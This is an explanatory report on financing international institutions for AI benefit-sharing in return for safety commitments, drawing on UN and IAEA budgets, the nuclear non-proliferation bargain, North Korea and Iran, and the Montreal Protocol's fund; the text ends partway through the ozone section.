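# Can International Institutions Without Taxing Power Govern AI's Gains and Risks Together?

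## How international institutions are paid for and what they can bargain with

International institutions, such as the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), are bodies that states set up by agreement to do things no state can easily do alone. Almost none of them has taxing power, meaning the legal authority to collect money from people, firms or transactions without asking for each payment. They rely on members' contributions, loans, fees and gifts. Governments now want such bodies to deal with the dangers of frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to spread gains that may otherwise go mostly to the few countries whose companies build those models. One proposal would give countries a share of the benefits in return for safety commitments, and withdraw it if they broke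 them. Whether a body that cannot tax could make that offer credibly is a practical question in 2026. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July and will hold a second in New York in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The target for a UN AI fund is $3 billion. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The UN's finance chief had warned throughout the summer that the organisation was about to run out of cash.

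### Where the money comes from

The UN's core work depends on assessed contributions, which are membership payments that states owe but that nobody can in practice force them to make. An agreed scale sets each state's share according to the size of its economy, and payment is due early in the year, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026). The regular budget for 2026, which covers daily running costs but not peacekeeping, is $3.45 billion. *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, puts the American share at $767 million, the Chinese share at about $635 million and India's at $35 million.

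Other bodies base each member's dues on how much it benefits. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) reviews the budgets of twenty institutions and gives two examples. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of international trade. Curl thinks an AI body should do the same, since states resent recurring bills whose size they do not control.

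Voluntary contributions are money that a state, firm or foundation chooses to give, often earmarked for a purpose the giver picks. In 2024 they made up over 75 per cent of the WHO's budget and 95 per cent of the International Organization for Migration's. Donors can stop giving at any time, which influences how institutions behave, or at least leads observers to suspect that it does. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus a global emergency because it feared losing China's money. The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) describes a general drift in UN funding towards "fragmented, conditional, and donor-driven" forms.

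In a replenishment, donors meet periodically to agree how much to put into a fund for the next few years. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria both raise money this way. Replenishments let managers plan ahead, but each pledge is still voluntary, and a later government may regret it.

Some institutions earn their own income. The World Bank and the IMF charge interest on loans, so they do not need annual contributions from members, although members had to provide the capital first. Others charge fees. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, got 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from sources such as publication sales and filing charges. The closest thing to a tax is a levy, in which a treaty or national law sets a charge on some activity and sends the proceeds to an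 international fund. France, for example, sends part of its charge on airline tickets to such a fund. States still have to pass the law, and they can repeal it.

By Curl's figures, an AI body would collect roughly $10 million a year if member states required the 45 or so companies able to build their own foundation models to buy an audit at about $200,000 each. Curl estimates that a body enforcing standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year and one sharing benefits $1 billion to $10 billion. Audit fees would therefore cover at most a fifth of the cost of enforcement and 1% of the cost of sharing benefits. The estimates are loose analogies with existing organisations, but even if they are considerably wrong, the benefits offered as an inducement would cost far more than inspections, which are affordable.

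### When a state does not pay

By early July 2026, only 119 of the UN's 193 members had paid their dues for the year, and only 51 had paid on time (Ellmers, *How the UN funding crisis will worsen in 2026*). In October, members owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget, and a single member owed over 90 per cent of that (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026). The United States had paid $725 million in September and still owed more than $4 billion, including peacekeeping.

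An old accounting rule made things worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to its members at the end of each budget period, even when the money was unspent because it had never come in. The General Assembly suspended the rule in June for a four-year trial. Without the suspension, the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 13 per cent of a year's regular budget, according to the controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, who told reporters that the reform was not a fix (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). The Secretariat has meanwhile cut 3,116 posts, but Secretary-General António Guterres told members that efficiency could not make up for unstable finances, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

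Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state whose arrears reach two full years of dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. There is no other enforceable consequence, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN80 Solvency Imperative* concludes that the rules provide "almost no effective incentive for compliance". According to the human rights group ISHR, Venezuela has passed the two-year threshold, with $38 million unpaid, more than sixteen times its 2025 assessment. ISHR also reports that the United States owed $1.5 billion, about forty times as much, but this was 181 per cent of its own assessment and so still below the threshold. If the United States reached the threshold, it would lose its vote in the Assembly but keep its veto in the Security Council.

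The Center on International Cooperation's *How to End the United Nations’ Current Financial Crisis* describes the problem as deliberate withholding by governments that can afford to pay. Withholding gives these governments more control. Schaefer, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome*, argues that it is reasonable for the big payers to want this, and that countries with little money at stake often vote on budgets that others must fund.

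Penalties for nonpayment can work better when the institution has something the debtor needs. The ITU stops technical assistance to members that do not pay, which matters to countries that rely on that help. But the largest payers usually need the least. Any AI body would have the same problem unless it controlled something that even rich members wanted.

### What could be shared, and what could be asked in return

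*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what there is to share. The paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Britain, separates the inputs to AI, the finished systems and the money they earn. Benefit sharing means arrangements that give other countries any of these.

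Development resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. States might pool computers, as European states pool particle physics research at CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues observe that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud access. Data, skills and knowledge are harder to take back once shared, though a country can lose the people it trains. By one estimate, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. The resources also depend on each other, so a country gains little from donated chips if it has nobody to run them.

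Access to systems can mean a consumer application, an API through which a country's own software calls a company's model, or model weights that anyone may download. Price is a barrier in low-income countries, where a year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240 in January 2025, at least a fifth of average annual income. Companies can also refuse access. Early in 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others. But a supplier cannot withdraw copies of model weights that have already been downloaded.

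Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on AI or on clinics. It could come from companies donating part of their profits, from a global fund, or from an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. It is also the easiest benefit to stop, if it is paid in instalments. But it depends more directly than the other benefits on someone agreeing to pay, and it does little for a country that wants a say in how AI develops.

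The value of all this depends on what a country already has. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so cheap access to a chatbot would not reach most people there.

In return, a state would make a safety commitment: a promise to limit a dangerous activity, test it, report on it or open it to inspection. Dennis and colleagues mention common safety standards, systems for monitoring risk, sharing information so that others can verify compliance, and a promise not to let high-risk models spread to non-members. A country with no AI developers could sign most of this and give up little. One that hopes to build an industry may fear that the rules would hold it back, and the most demanding version would require it to give up its own risky development and live on shared gains. Testing commitments are also only as good as the tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute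 finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Some benefits work against the commitments they are meant to secure. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which tempts the follower to join a race it would otherwise have skipped. Money and finished applications carry less of this risk than computing power does.

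Another problem is that the United States and China, whose conduct matters most for frontier risk, would be suppliers in the exchange, and a share of AI's benefits is no inducement to a country that already has them. Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency to win agreement on AI guardrails, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs both countries on board. The two countries might gain markets, diplomatic support and other states' promises not to spread dangerous models from the exchange. These may have some value to them, but not obviously enough to make them accept inspection.

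### When a promise changes behaviour

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe, because the party making it will still want to keep it when the time comes or cannot easily back out. The exchange needs two such commitments, one to deliver the benefit if a state keeps its word and one to withhold it if the state does not. Donors who lose interest weaken the first commitment, and suppliers who want a country's business or friendship weaken the second. Dennis and colleagues list market share and alliances among the main reasons frontier states would share AI.

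A small calculation makes the point exact. It is a simplified illustration with made-up numbers. Let B be the value of the benefit to the state and C the cost of keeping the commitment. Let p be the chance that the benefit arrives if the state complies, and q the chance that it arrives anyway if the state does not. A state that complies can expect p × B − C. A state that breaks its word can expect q × B. Complying is the better choice when

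(p − q) × B > C

Call this the compliance condition. With B at 100 and C at 30, it gives the following results.

| p | q | (p − q) × B | Does the state comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 20 | No |

Increasing the benefit is a poor way to make up for unreliable delivery. If the state would have a 0.5 chance of receiving the benefit by complying (p) and a 0.4 chance without complying (q), the benefit would have to be worth more than 300, three times its original value, before the state complied. Once q reaches 0.7, even guaranteeing the original benefit isn't enough, because compliance then adds only 30 to what the state expects to receive, which just equals the cost of the commitment.

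The value of q rises if the institution misses the breach or its members don't agree to punish it. It also rises if the state has an outside option, another way to get the same benefit without keeping the commitment. For AI, the outside option looks like the more serious worry. In a summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, because open models have had hundreds of millions of downloads across more than 150 countries and API prices are falling fast. This is good for development, but it makes access less useful for bargaining, including in proposals to tie AI access to safety rules.

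### The payers' problem

The value of p depends on people with money, who face a free-rider problem. Lower risk from AI is close to what economists call a public good, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain that each actor is tempted to pay too little because it can enjoy the safety that others pay for.

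Suppose ten states could finance a fund that buys safety commitments, and each state gains 20 cents from every dollar that any of them pays. Together they gain $2 per dollar, so the fund is worth having. Yet a state that pays a dollar gets only 20 cents of that back, which leaves it 80 cents worse off than if it had not paid, whatever the other nine do. If all ten pay a dollar, each gains $1 overall. If only nine pay, the tenth gains $1.80. Because every state can see this, none pays and none gains anything.

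Real payers are not identical. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when some member gains enough from a public good to provide it regardless of the others. In the example, a state that gained $1.20 from each dollar it contributed would pay. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves, but add that uncoordinated moves by rivals could also contribute to a race.

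Taxing power would address the payers' problem. An authority able to collect a dollar from each of the ten states would leave every one of them a dollar better off. It would also make the benefit more reliable, which raises p. The UN's assessed contributions have the same aim, but the UN cannot collect them by force, and some members fall into arrears. Taxing power would not by itself lower q, however. Even if an AI body had a guaranteed income, some members would still be reluctant to cut off an ally, and a state that was cut off could still download a model from elsewhere.

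Earlier exchanges over nuclear technology, ozone-depleting chemicals, climate finance and vaccines provide a test of this reasoning, because one can check whether the benefit arrived in each case and whether anyone could withhold it. They also involve factors the formula leaves out. Within a government, the ministry that receives the benefit may not be the one that bears the cost. A state may keep a bad bargain to protect its reputation in other negotiations, or refuse a good one because the terms look like coercion, a danger that Dennis and colleagues take seriously for poorer countries. The cost, C, can also change. A country that has used shared money to train its own model testers will find testing cheaper than when it signed, and may come to want the rules for its own benefit.

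## The nuclear bargain: civilian technology in exchange for not building weapons

The nuclear bargain is the oldest of these exchanges, and advocates of an international AI agency usually start from it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN that states share the peaceful uses of the atom through an international body. States founded that body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna in 1957, and opened the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) for signature in 1968. Nearly every state has since joined the treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

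### What each side promised

Under the NPT, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states and promise under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they let the IAEA check this through safeguards, which include inspections, cameras, seals and material accounts and cover all their peaceful nuclear work.

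In return, states without nuclear weapons keep the right to civilian nuclear energy under Article IV, and members able to help them develop it agree to do so. Under Article VI, every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five with weapons. These promises are much vaguer than the ones the states without weapons make. Inspectors can often tell whether a state's uranium matches its declarations, but Article IV sets no amount or deadline for help and does not list who must supply what, so nobody can establish whether a state has received enough.

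The IAEA's founding Statute directs the agency to spread nuclear technology and to make sure that its help serves no military purpose. On paper, if a state breaks its safeguards obligations, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can cut off assistance, ask for equipment back and report the state to the UN Security Council. But the Statute also forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions that go beyond the Statute, and IAEA members can receive help whether or not they have joined the NPT. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and has never signed the treaty, receives this help.

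### Inspections from dues, help from gifts

The IAEA funds inspections and help with civilian technology differently. Members pay for inspections through assessed contributions to the regular budget. That budget is €442.1 million for 2026, with no increase from 2025, even for inflation, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Nuclear verification takes €171.4 million, or 39 per cent of the operating portion, far more than any other programme.

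The help is called technical cooperation and consists of training, visiting experts and equipment for uses such as radiotherapy, pest control and mapping groundwater. The regular budget provides €31.1 million for the staff who manage it, but the projects depend mostly on the Technical Cooperation Fund. Contributions to this fund are voluntary, although members agree on a yearly target and each has a suggested share. For 2026 the agency expects €129.1 million for projects, including €92.1 million in core funding and €35.0 million in additional gifts.

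Members come close to meeting the target. In 2024 they paid €91.2 million of a €96 million target, or 95.0 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Of the 177 members, 111 paid their share or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. The United States and China together supplied about 41 per cent of the money. Over the decade from 2015, the share of the target paid never fell below 92 per cent. In 2025 it reached 99.6 per cent of a €98 million target, according to the *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2026), issued by a bloc of developing countries.

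The compulsory budget has done worse. In May 2026 the EU told the agency's budget committee that €124.2 million of regular contributions was outstanding, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment (EU, 2026). By June more than half of the members had not paid for the year, and the EU was responding to a warning from the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that there was money to operate only until mid-August. The United States and China account for 45 per cent of the annual budget and have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. A state that wants to put pressure on the agency or save money can do more by withholding a large compulsory payment than a small voluntary one.

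Voluntary money is not necessarily more reliable, because members set the target themselves, at a level the main donors will accept. A fund that is 99.6 per cent full may still be too small. The G77 complains that the programme's resources are not "sufficient, assured and predictable" and have not kept pace with the number of countries asking for help. Extra donations fell in 2025. The G77 also wants the regular budget to treat promotion, safety and safeguards as equally important, as it had argued in February (G77, 2026).

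In the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C, the chance p that a well-behaved state receives technical cooperation is fairly high, but the benefit B is limited. By the IAEA's count, the programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024 with total resources of €135.4 million, or about €0.9 million each. A cancer clinic may value that a great deal, but a power reactor costs billions, and reactors are supplied by states and companies rather than the IAEA.

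### Whether anyone could withhold the help

The chance q that a state gets the help without keeping its word is high, and most recipients want the help to be unconditional. The G77 holds that technical cooperation should be free of "any form of conditionality", and that it should not depend on a country's nuclear security arrangements. Even European governments, which worry more about proliferation, support the programme's "non-discriminatory nature", as the EU put it in June 2026. The condition the agency does routinely enforce is financial. Most recipients owe 5 per cent of the cost of their national projects, and must pay at least half of that share before work begins.

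In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had together received more than $55 million in technical cooperation from 1997 to 2007. That is an average of about $1.25 million per country per year. The United States listed all four as sponsors of terrorism and was the fund's largest contributor.

One argument for this leniency is that poorer countries would see a conditional programme as one more tool of powerful countries, and might then resist inspections as well. Another is that a farmer in Sudan who benefits from a pest-control project has no influence over nuclear policy. But leniency also means that a state would lose little of the benefit by misbehaving, so most of it can't act as an inducement.

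Commercial nuclear trade is worth far more, and the supplier states do control it. In 1974 India exploded a device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and from 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India went without for years, but in 2008 the group exempted it at American urging, although India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. The United States wanted a strategic partner, and its firms wanted the sales. India thus obtained much of what other countries had received for committing not to build weapons.

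### Did the help buy restraint?

Some research suggests that civilian nuclear help did the opposite of what its designers intended. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. After controlling statistically for other influences such as wealth and conflict, he found that countries receiving such help were more likely to begin a weapons programme or build a bomb. The effect was stronger for countries that faced a military threat. The proposed explanation is that civilian cooperation trains scientists and supplies materials that also have military uses. This makes a bomb cheaper to build, so a leader who later feels threatened is more likely to try.

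Weapons programmes are rare, so even a large relative effect would leave the annual chance of a country starting one low. By common counts, fewer than two dozen states have ever pursued a bomb. Over the several thousand country-years in a study of this length, that is a chance of roughly 0.3 per cent per country per year, and a fivefold increase would leave it below 2 per cent. Most countries that received civilian nuclear help never tried to build a weapon.

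*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, separating the aid by subject. It found that help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel, was a significant predictor of decisions to pursue nuclear weapons after 1972. The programme's largest areas are now health, food and safety, so this finding doesn't condemn it in its current form. But it does expose a problem with the exchange, because a state tempted by the bomb will most value fuel-cycle help, which also brings the bomb closer. Radiotherapy machines are safer to provide, but few governments would abandon a weapons programme to get them.

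Other scholars dispute the connection. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, separated ordinary civilian cooperation from "sensitive" help with weapon design, bomb-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He found that only the sensitive help spread weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a civilian programme gives a state more technical capacity but argues that its political effects work against proliferation. A state with power reactors attracts more scrutiny, so others are more likely to catch a secret weapons effort, and it has more to lose from sanctions that interrupt its fuel supply.

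A government that already wants a bomb also has a reason to sign civilian agreements, which would produce Fuhrmann's pattern even if the agreements had no effect on whether governments sought weapons. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, ran several robustness tests on the main variables in this literature and found that few of them explain or predict proliferation well. With so few cases, small differences in coding can change the result. The evidence is too weak to show that civilian help caused much proliferation, and it is weaker still for the claim that such help, by itself, persuaded governments not to build weapons.

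The treaty may have worked for reasons other than this bargain. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, found that states that ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states with no interest in the bomb are the most likely to sign. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, attribute the result to the United States and the Soviet Union acting somewhat like a cartel. They argue that each preferred that neither side's allies have the bomb, so each restrained its own allies and both pressured other states. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux, who uses the nuclear case to think about AI, takes a similar view of why the treaty became possible.

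*The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (Gibbons, 2022) gives more of the credit to Washington alone. American officials spent decades persuading, rewarding and sometimes coercing other governments into joining the treaty and its later additions, and the governments with the closest ties to the United States were the easiest to bring in. Security guarantees were part of this effort. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) found that states protected by a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek their own weapons.

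These pressures combined in South Korea, which in the mid-1970s was buying a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for bombs. American officials let Seoul know that it risked losing loans for its civilian reactors and the alliance itself, and Seoul cancelled the purchase. Civilian technology mattered, but as part of a much larger package that one government controlled and was clearly prepared to withdraw. South Korea had no other comparable protector. Its B was enormous and its q was low, and neither would have been true of anything the IAEA could offer.

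### North Korea and the reactors that never ran

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, came closer than the NPT to an explicit trade. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, the related processing plant and two larger reactors under construction, all under IAEA monitoring. In return it would receive two light-water reactors, a design less convenient for bomb-making, by a target date of 2003. It would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

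In 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to deliver this, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO). KEDO had no income of its own. South Korea agreed to pay 70 per cent of the cost of the reactors, which KEDO estimated at $4.6 billion, and Japan pledged the equivalent of $1 billion. The EU joined in 1997 and made smaller yearly payments. The United States took responsibility for the oil, and Congress approved the money one year at a time, often with new conditions attached. American payments to KEDO ranged from $9.5 million in 1995 to $90.5 million in 2002 and totalled about $404 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin). The oil often came late, and KEDO went into debt to buy it.

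North Korea received roughly 3.5 million tonnes of oil but never got the reactors. Workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and announced that it was leaving the NPT. KEDO suspended construction at the end of 2003, with about a third of the work done and some $1.5 billion spent, and ended the project in 2006. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

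People still argue about who broke the deal. American critics point to the enrichment work, which began while the oil was still being delivered. North Korea pointed to the late deliveries and to reactors that were years behind schedule. Both complaints have a basis, and each corresponds to one half of the compliance condition. The reactors were easy to withhold, because KEDO was not to deliver the key nuclear parts until the IAEA was satisfied that North Korea had accounted for its past activities. That kept q close to zero for the most valuable item. But the payers' delays also reduced p. With the earlier illustrative figures, a benefit of 100 and a cost of 30, a state that gets nothing after a breach will comply only while it thinks the chance of delivery is above 0.3. North Korea saw bare foundations in the year before its reactors were due, and might well have put the chance lower.

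The oil had the opposite fault. North Korea received it for several years while it was cheating, because nobody had proved the cheating.

Still, the bargain kept Yongbyon from producing new plutonium for eight years, and the two larger reactors, which could have made enough for dozens of bombs a year, were never finished. The oil supplied in return, a few hundred thousand tonnes a year, was cheap by comparison.

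### Iran: a penalty too small to matter

The IAEA did withhold some technical cooperation from Iran. Iran joined the NPT at the start, but in 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed nuclear sites that the government had not declared. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and that December the Council restricted the agency's technical cooperation with Iran to purposes such as food, medicine and safety. In March 2007 the Board suspended, wholly or partly, 22 of the 55 projects involving Iran.

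Iran was then running a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The suspension had no visible effect on the programme, and it is hard to see how it could have. The projects were worth perhaps one or two million dollars a year, and Iran had large oil revenues. Iran could also get the things it cared about elsewhere. It had obtained centrifuge designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Russia was building Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, which the Security Council deliberately left out of the sanctions.

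The 2015 nuclear deal offered Iran a bigger benefit and had more effect. Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds and its stock of enriched uranium by 98 per cent, and other states lifted sanctions on its oil and banks. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping the limits, but in May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. No institution could compensate Iran for the loss, so once the largest supplier of the benefit withdrew, p fell and Iran stopped honouring its commitment.

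By June 2025 Iran held more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, and Grossi told the Board that the agency could not offer assurance that the programme was peaceful. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran had not credibly explained the presence of undeclared nuclear material at three locations, which the agency linked to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack later in the twelve-day campaign. Most of the UN sanctions from before 2015, including the restriction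 on technical cooperation, came back into force that September, though Russia and China dispute this.

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to sites in Iran that had not been bombed. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA inspected only Bushehr in the quarter before its Board met in November 2026. The agency has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and cannot account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. It does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

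Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied at the November Board meeting that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), an Iranian state media account. The law favours Grossi, since the safeguards agreement still binds Iran. But the attacks have raised C, the burden of complying, for Iran and perhaps for others. A state that tells inspectors where its nuclear material is must now consider that an enemy may learn it too. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the conflict had a "detrimental effect" on safeguards (IAEA, 2026).

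Against all this, technical cooperation is almost beside the point. Iran paid nothing towards the fund's 2024 target, when its suggested share was €342,720.

### The promise to disarm

The non-nuclear states' other complaint is about Article VI. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, which the nuclear-armed states cite as evidence of good faith. But most of that reduction happened by the early 2000s, and all five are now modernising their forces. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. More than 70 states have joined a separate 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

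NPT members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. The 2026 review conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row after 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. American delegates insisted on wording that faulted Iran, which refused and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites, according to diplomats quoted in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). On other issues, delegates had come "remarkably close" to agreement, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

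They had come close to consensus partly by giving up on disarmament. Successive drafts weakened much of the language on what nuclear states must do (Inter Press Service, 2026), and the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the absence of new commitments to the intransigence of the five nuclear-weapon states. The text that failed over Iran would therefore have done little to meet the complaint about disarmament even if it had been adopted.

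The compliance condition also applies to the five nuclear-armed members, which commit to disarm and benefit from nearly every other state staying without nuclear weapons. They enjoy that benefit whether or not they disarm, so q is almost as high as p and the product on the left of the formula is close to zero. Non-nuclear states could change this only by threatening to leave the treaty, and any member may leave at three months' notice. For most of them the threat would not be credible, since leaving would alarm their neighbours and put their nuclear trade at risk, and many have allies who would object. In the 56 years since the treaty came into force, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

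## The ozone fund: paying developing countries to phase out chemicals

The IAEA offered states a modest benefit that it rarely withheld. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, has a much better record and is the strongest evidence that a body without taxing power can tie money to a safety duty. The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, were destroying it. The treaty's 198 members have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

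Rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and accepted cuts first. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period in which they could increase their use of the chemicals. China and India still stayed out. Most of their households had no refrigerator yet, and neither government wanted to pay more for substitutes that Western companies controlled. Their growing production could eventually have offset much of the rich countries' cuts. In London in 1990, members therefore agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

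### How the fund works

For each replenishment, a panel of technical experts first estimates how much money developing countries will need over the next three years to meet their targets. All members then negotiate a total, and the developed countries divide it among themselves using the UN's scale of assessments. Over the fund's life, they have paid roughly 90% of what they owed. Russia and other former Soviet states accounted for much of the shortfall in the early decades.

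To get money, a developing country draws up a plan with the World Bank or one of three UN agencies and submits it to the fund's executive committee. The committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries, and it normally decides by consensus. If it voted, a project would need two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients could set terms or award money without support from the other group.

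The fund pays only the agreed extra cost of switching. A refrigerator factory that gives up CFCs can claim for new equipment, safety measures and training, but not for expanding its output, and it normally has to destroy the old equipment. For larger plans, the committee pays in instalments, releasing each later one after independent verifiers confirm that the country has kept to its limit. The agreement states how much the country loses for each tonne over that limit. In 1999 the committee promised China $150 million on these terms, spread over about ten years, to close its CFC factories.

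The treaty also makes developing countries' obligations depend on the help they receive. Under Article 5, their capacity to meet those obligations "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. If a country cannot comply because the help was inadequate, it may notify the other members, who cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. The nuclear treaty has no comparable clause for states without nuclear weapons.

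The sums are small. Every three-year budget from 1994 to 2023 was between $450 million and $573 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. The budget for 2024–2026 rose to $965 million. By late 2025 the committee had approved a total of $4.27 billion, and agencies had completed 90 per cent of more than 10,000 projects, according to a briefing by the campaign group EIA (2025). The approved funding averages about $0.8 million a year for each of the 147 developing countries that report to the fund, similar to the average for the IAEA's technical cooperation, though China received far more than most.

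Developing countries stopped reporting any significant use of CFCs in 2010. The fund's work has since moved to two other families of chemicals, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs, do less damage to the ozone layer, and developing countries must phase them out by 2030. In the latest year for which EIA gives data, the 147 countries used 12,857 tonnes of HCFCs, weighted by the chemicals' harm to ozone. That was 64 per cent below their baseline, compared with the 35 per cent cut the treaty required at the time. HFCs do not harm ozone but trap a great deal of heat, and members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them.

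Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The targets are loose, however, so a country can meet them without doing much. Negotiators set the baselines expecting countries to use more HFCs as they gave up HCFCs. EIA calculates that 61 of the 73 national plans approved by late 2025 would let consumption in 2029 exceed its 2020–2022 average.

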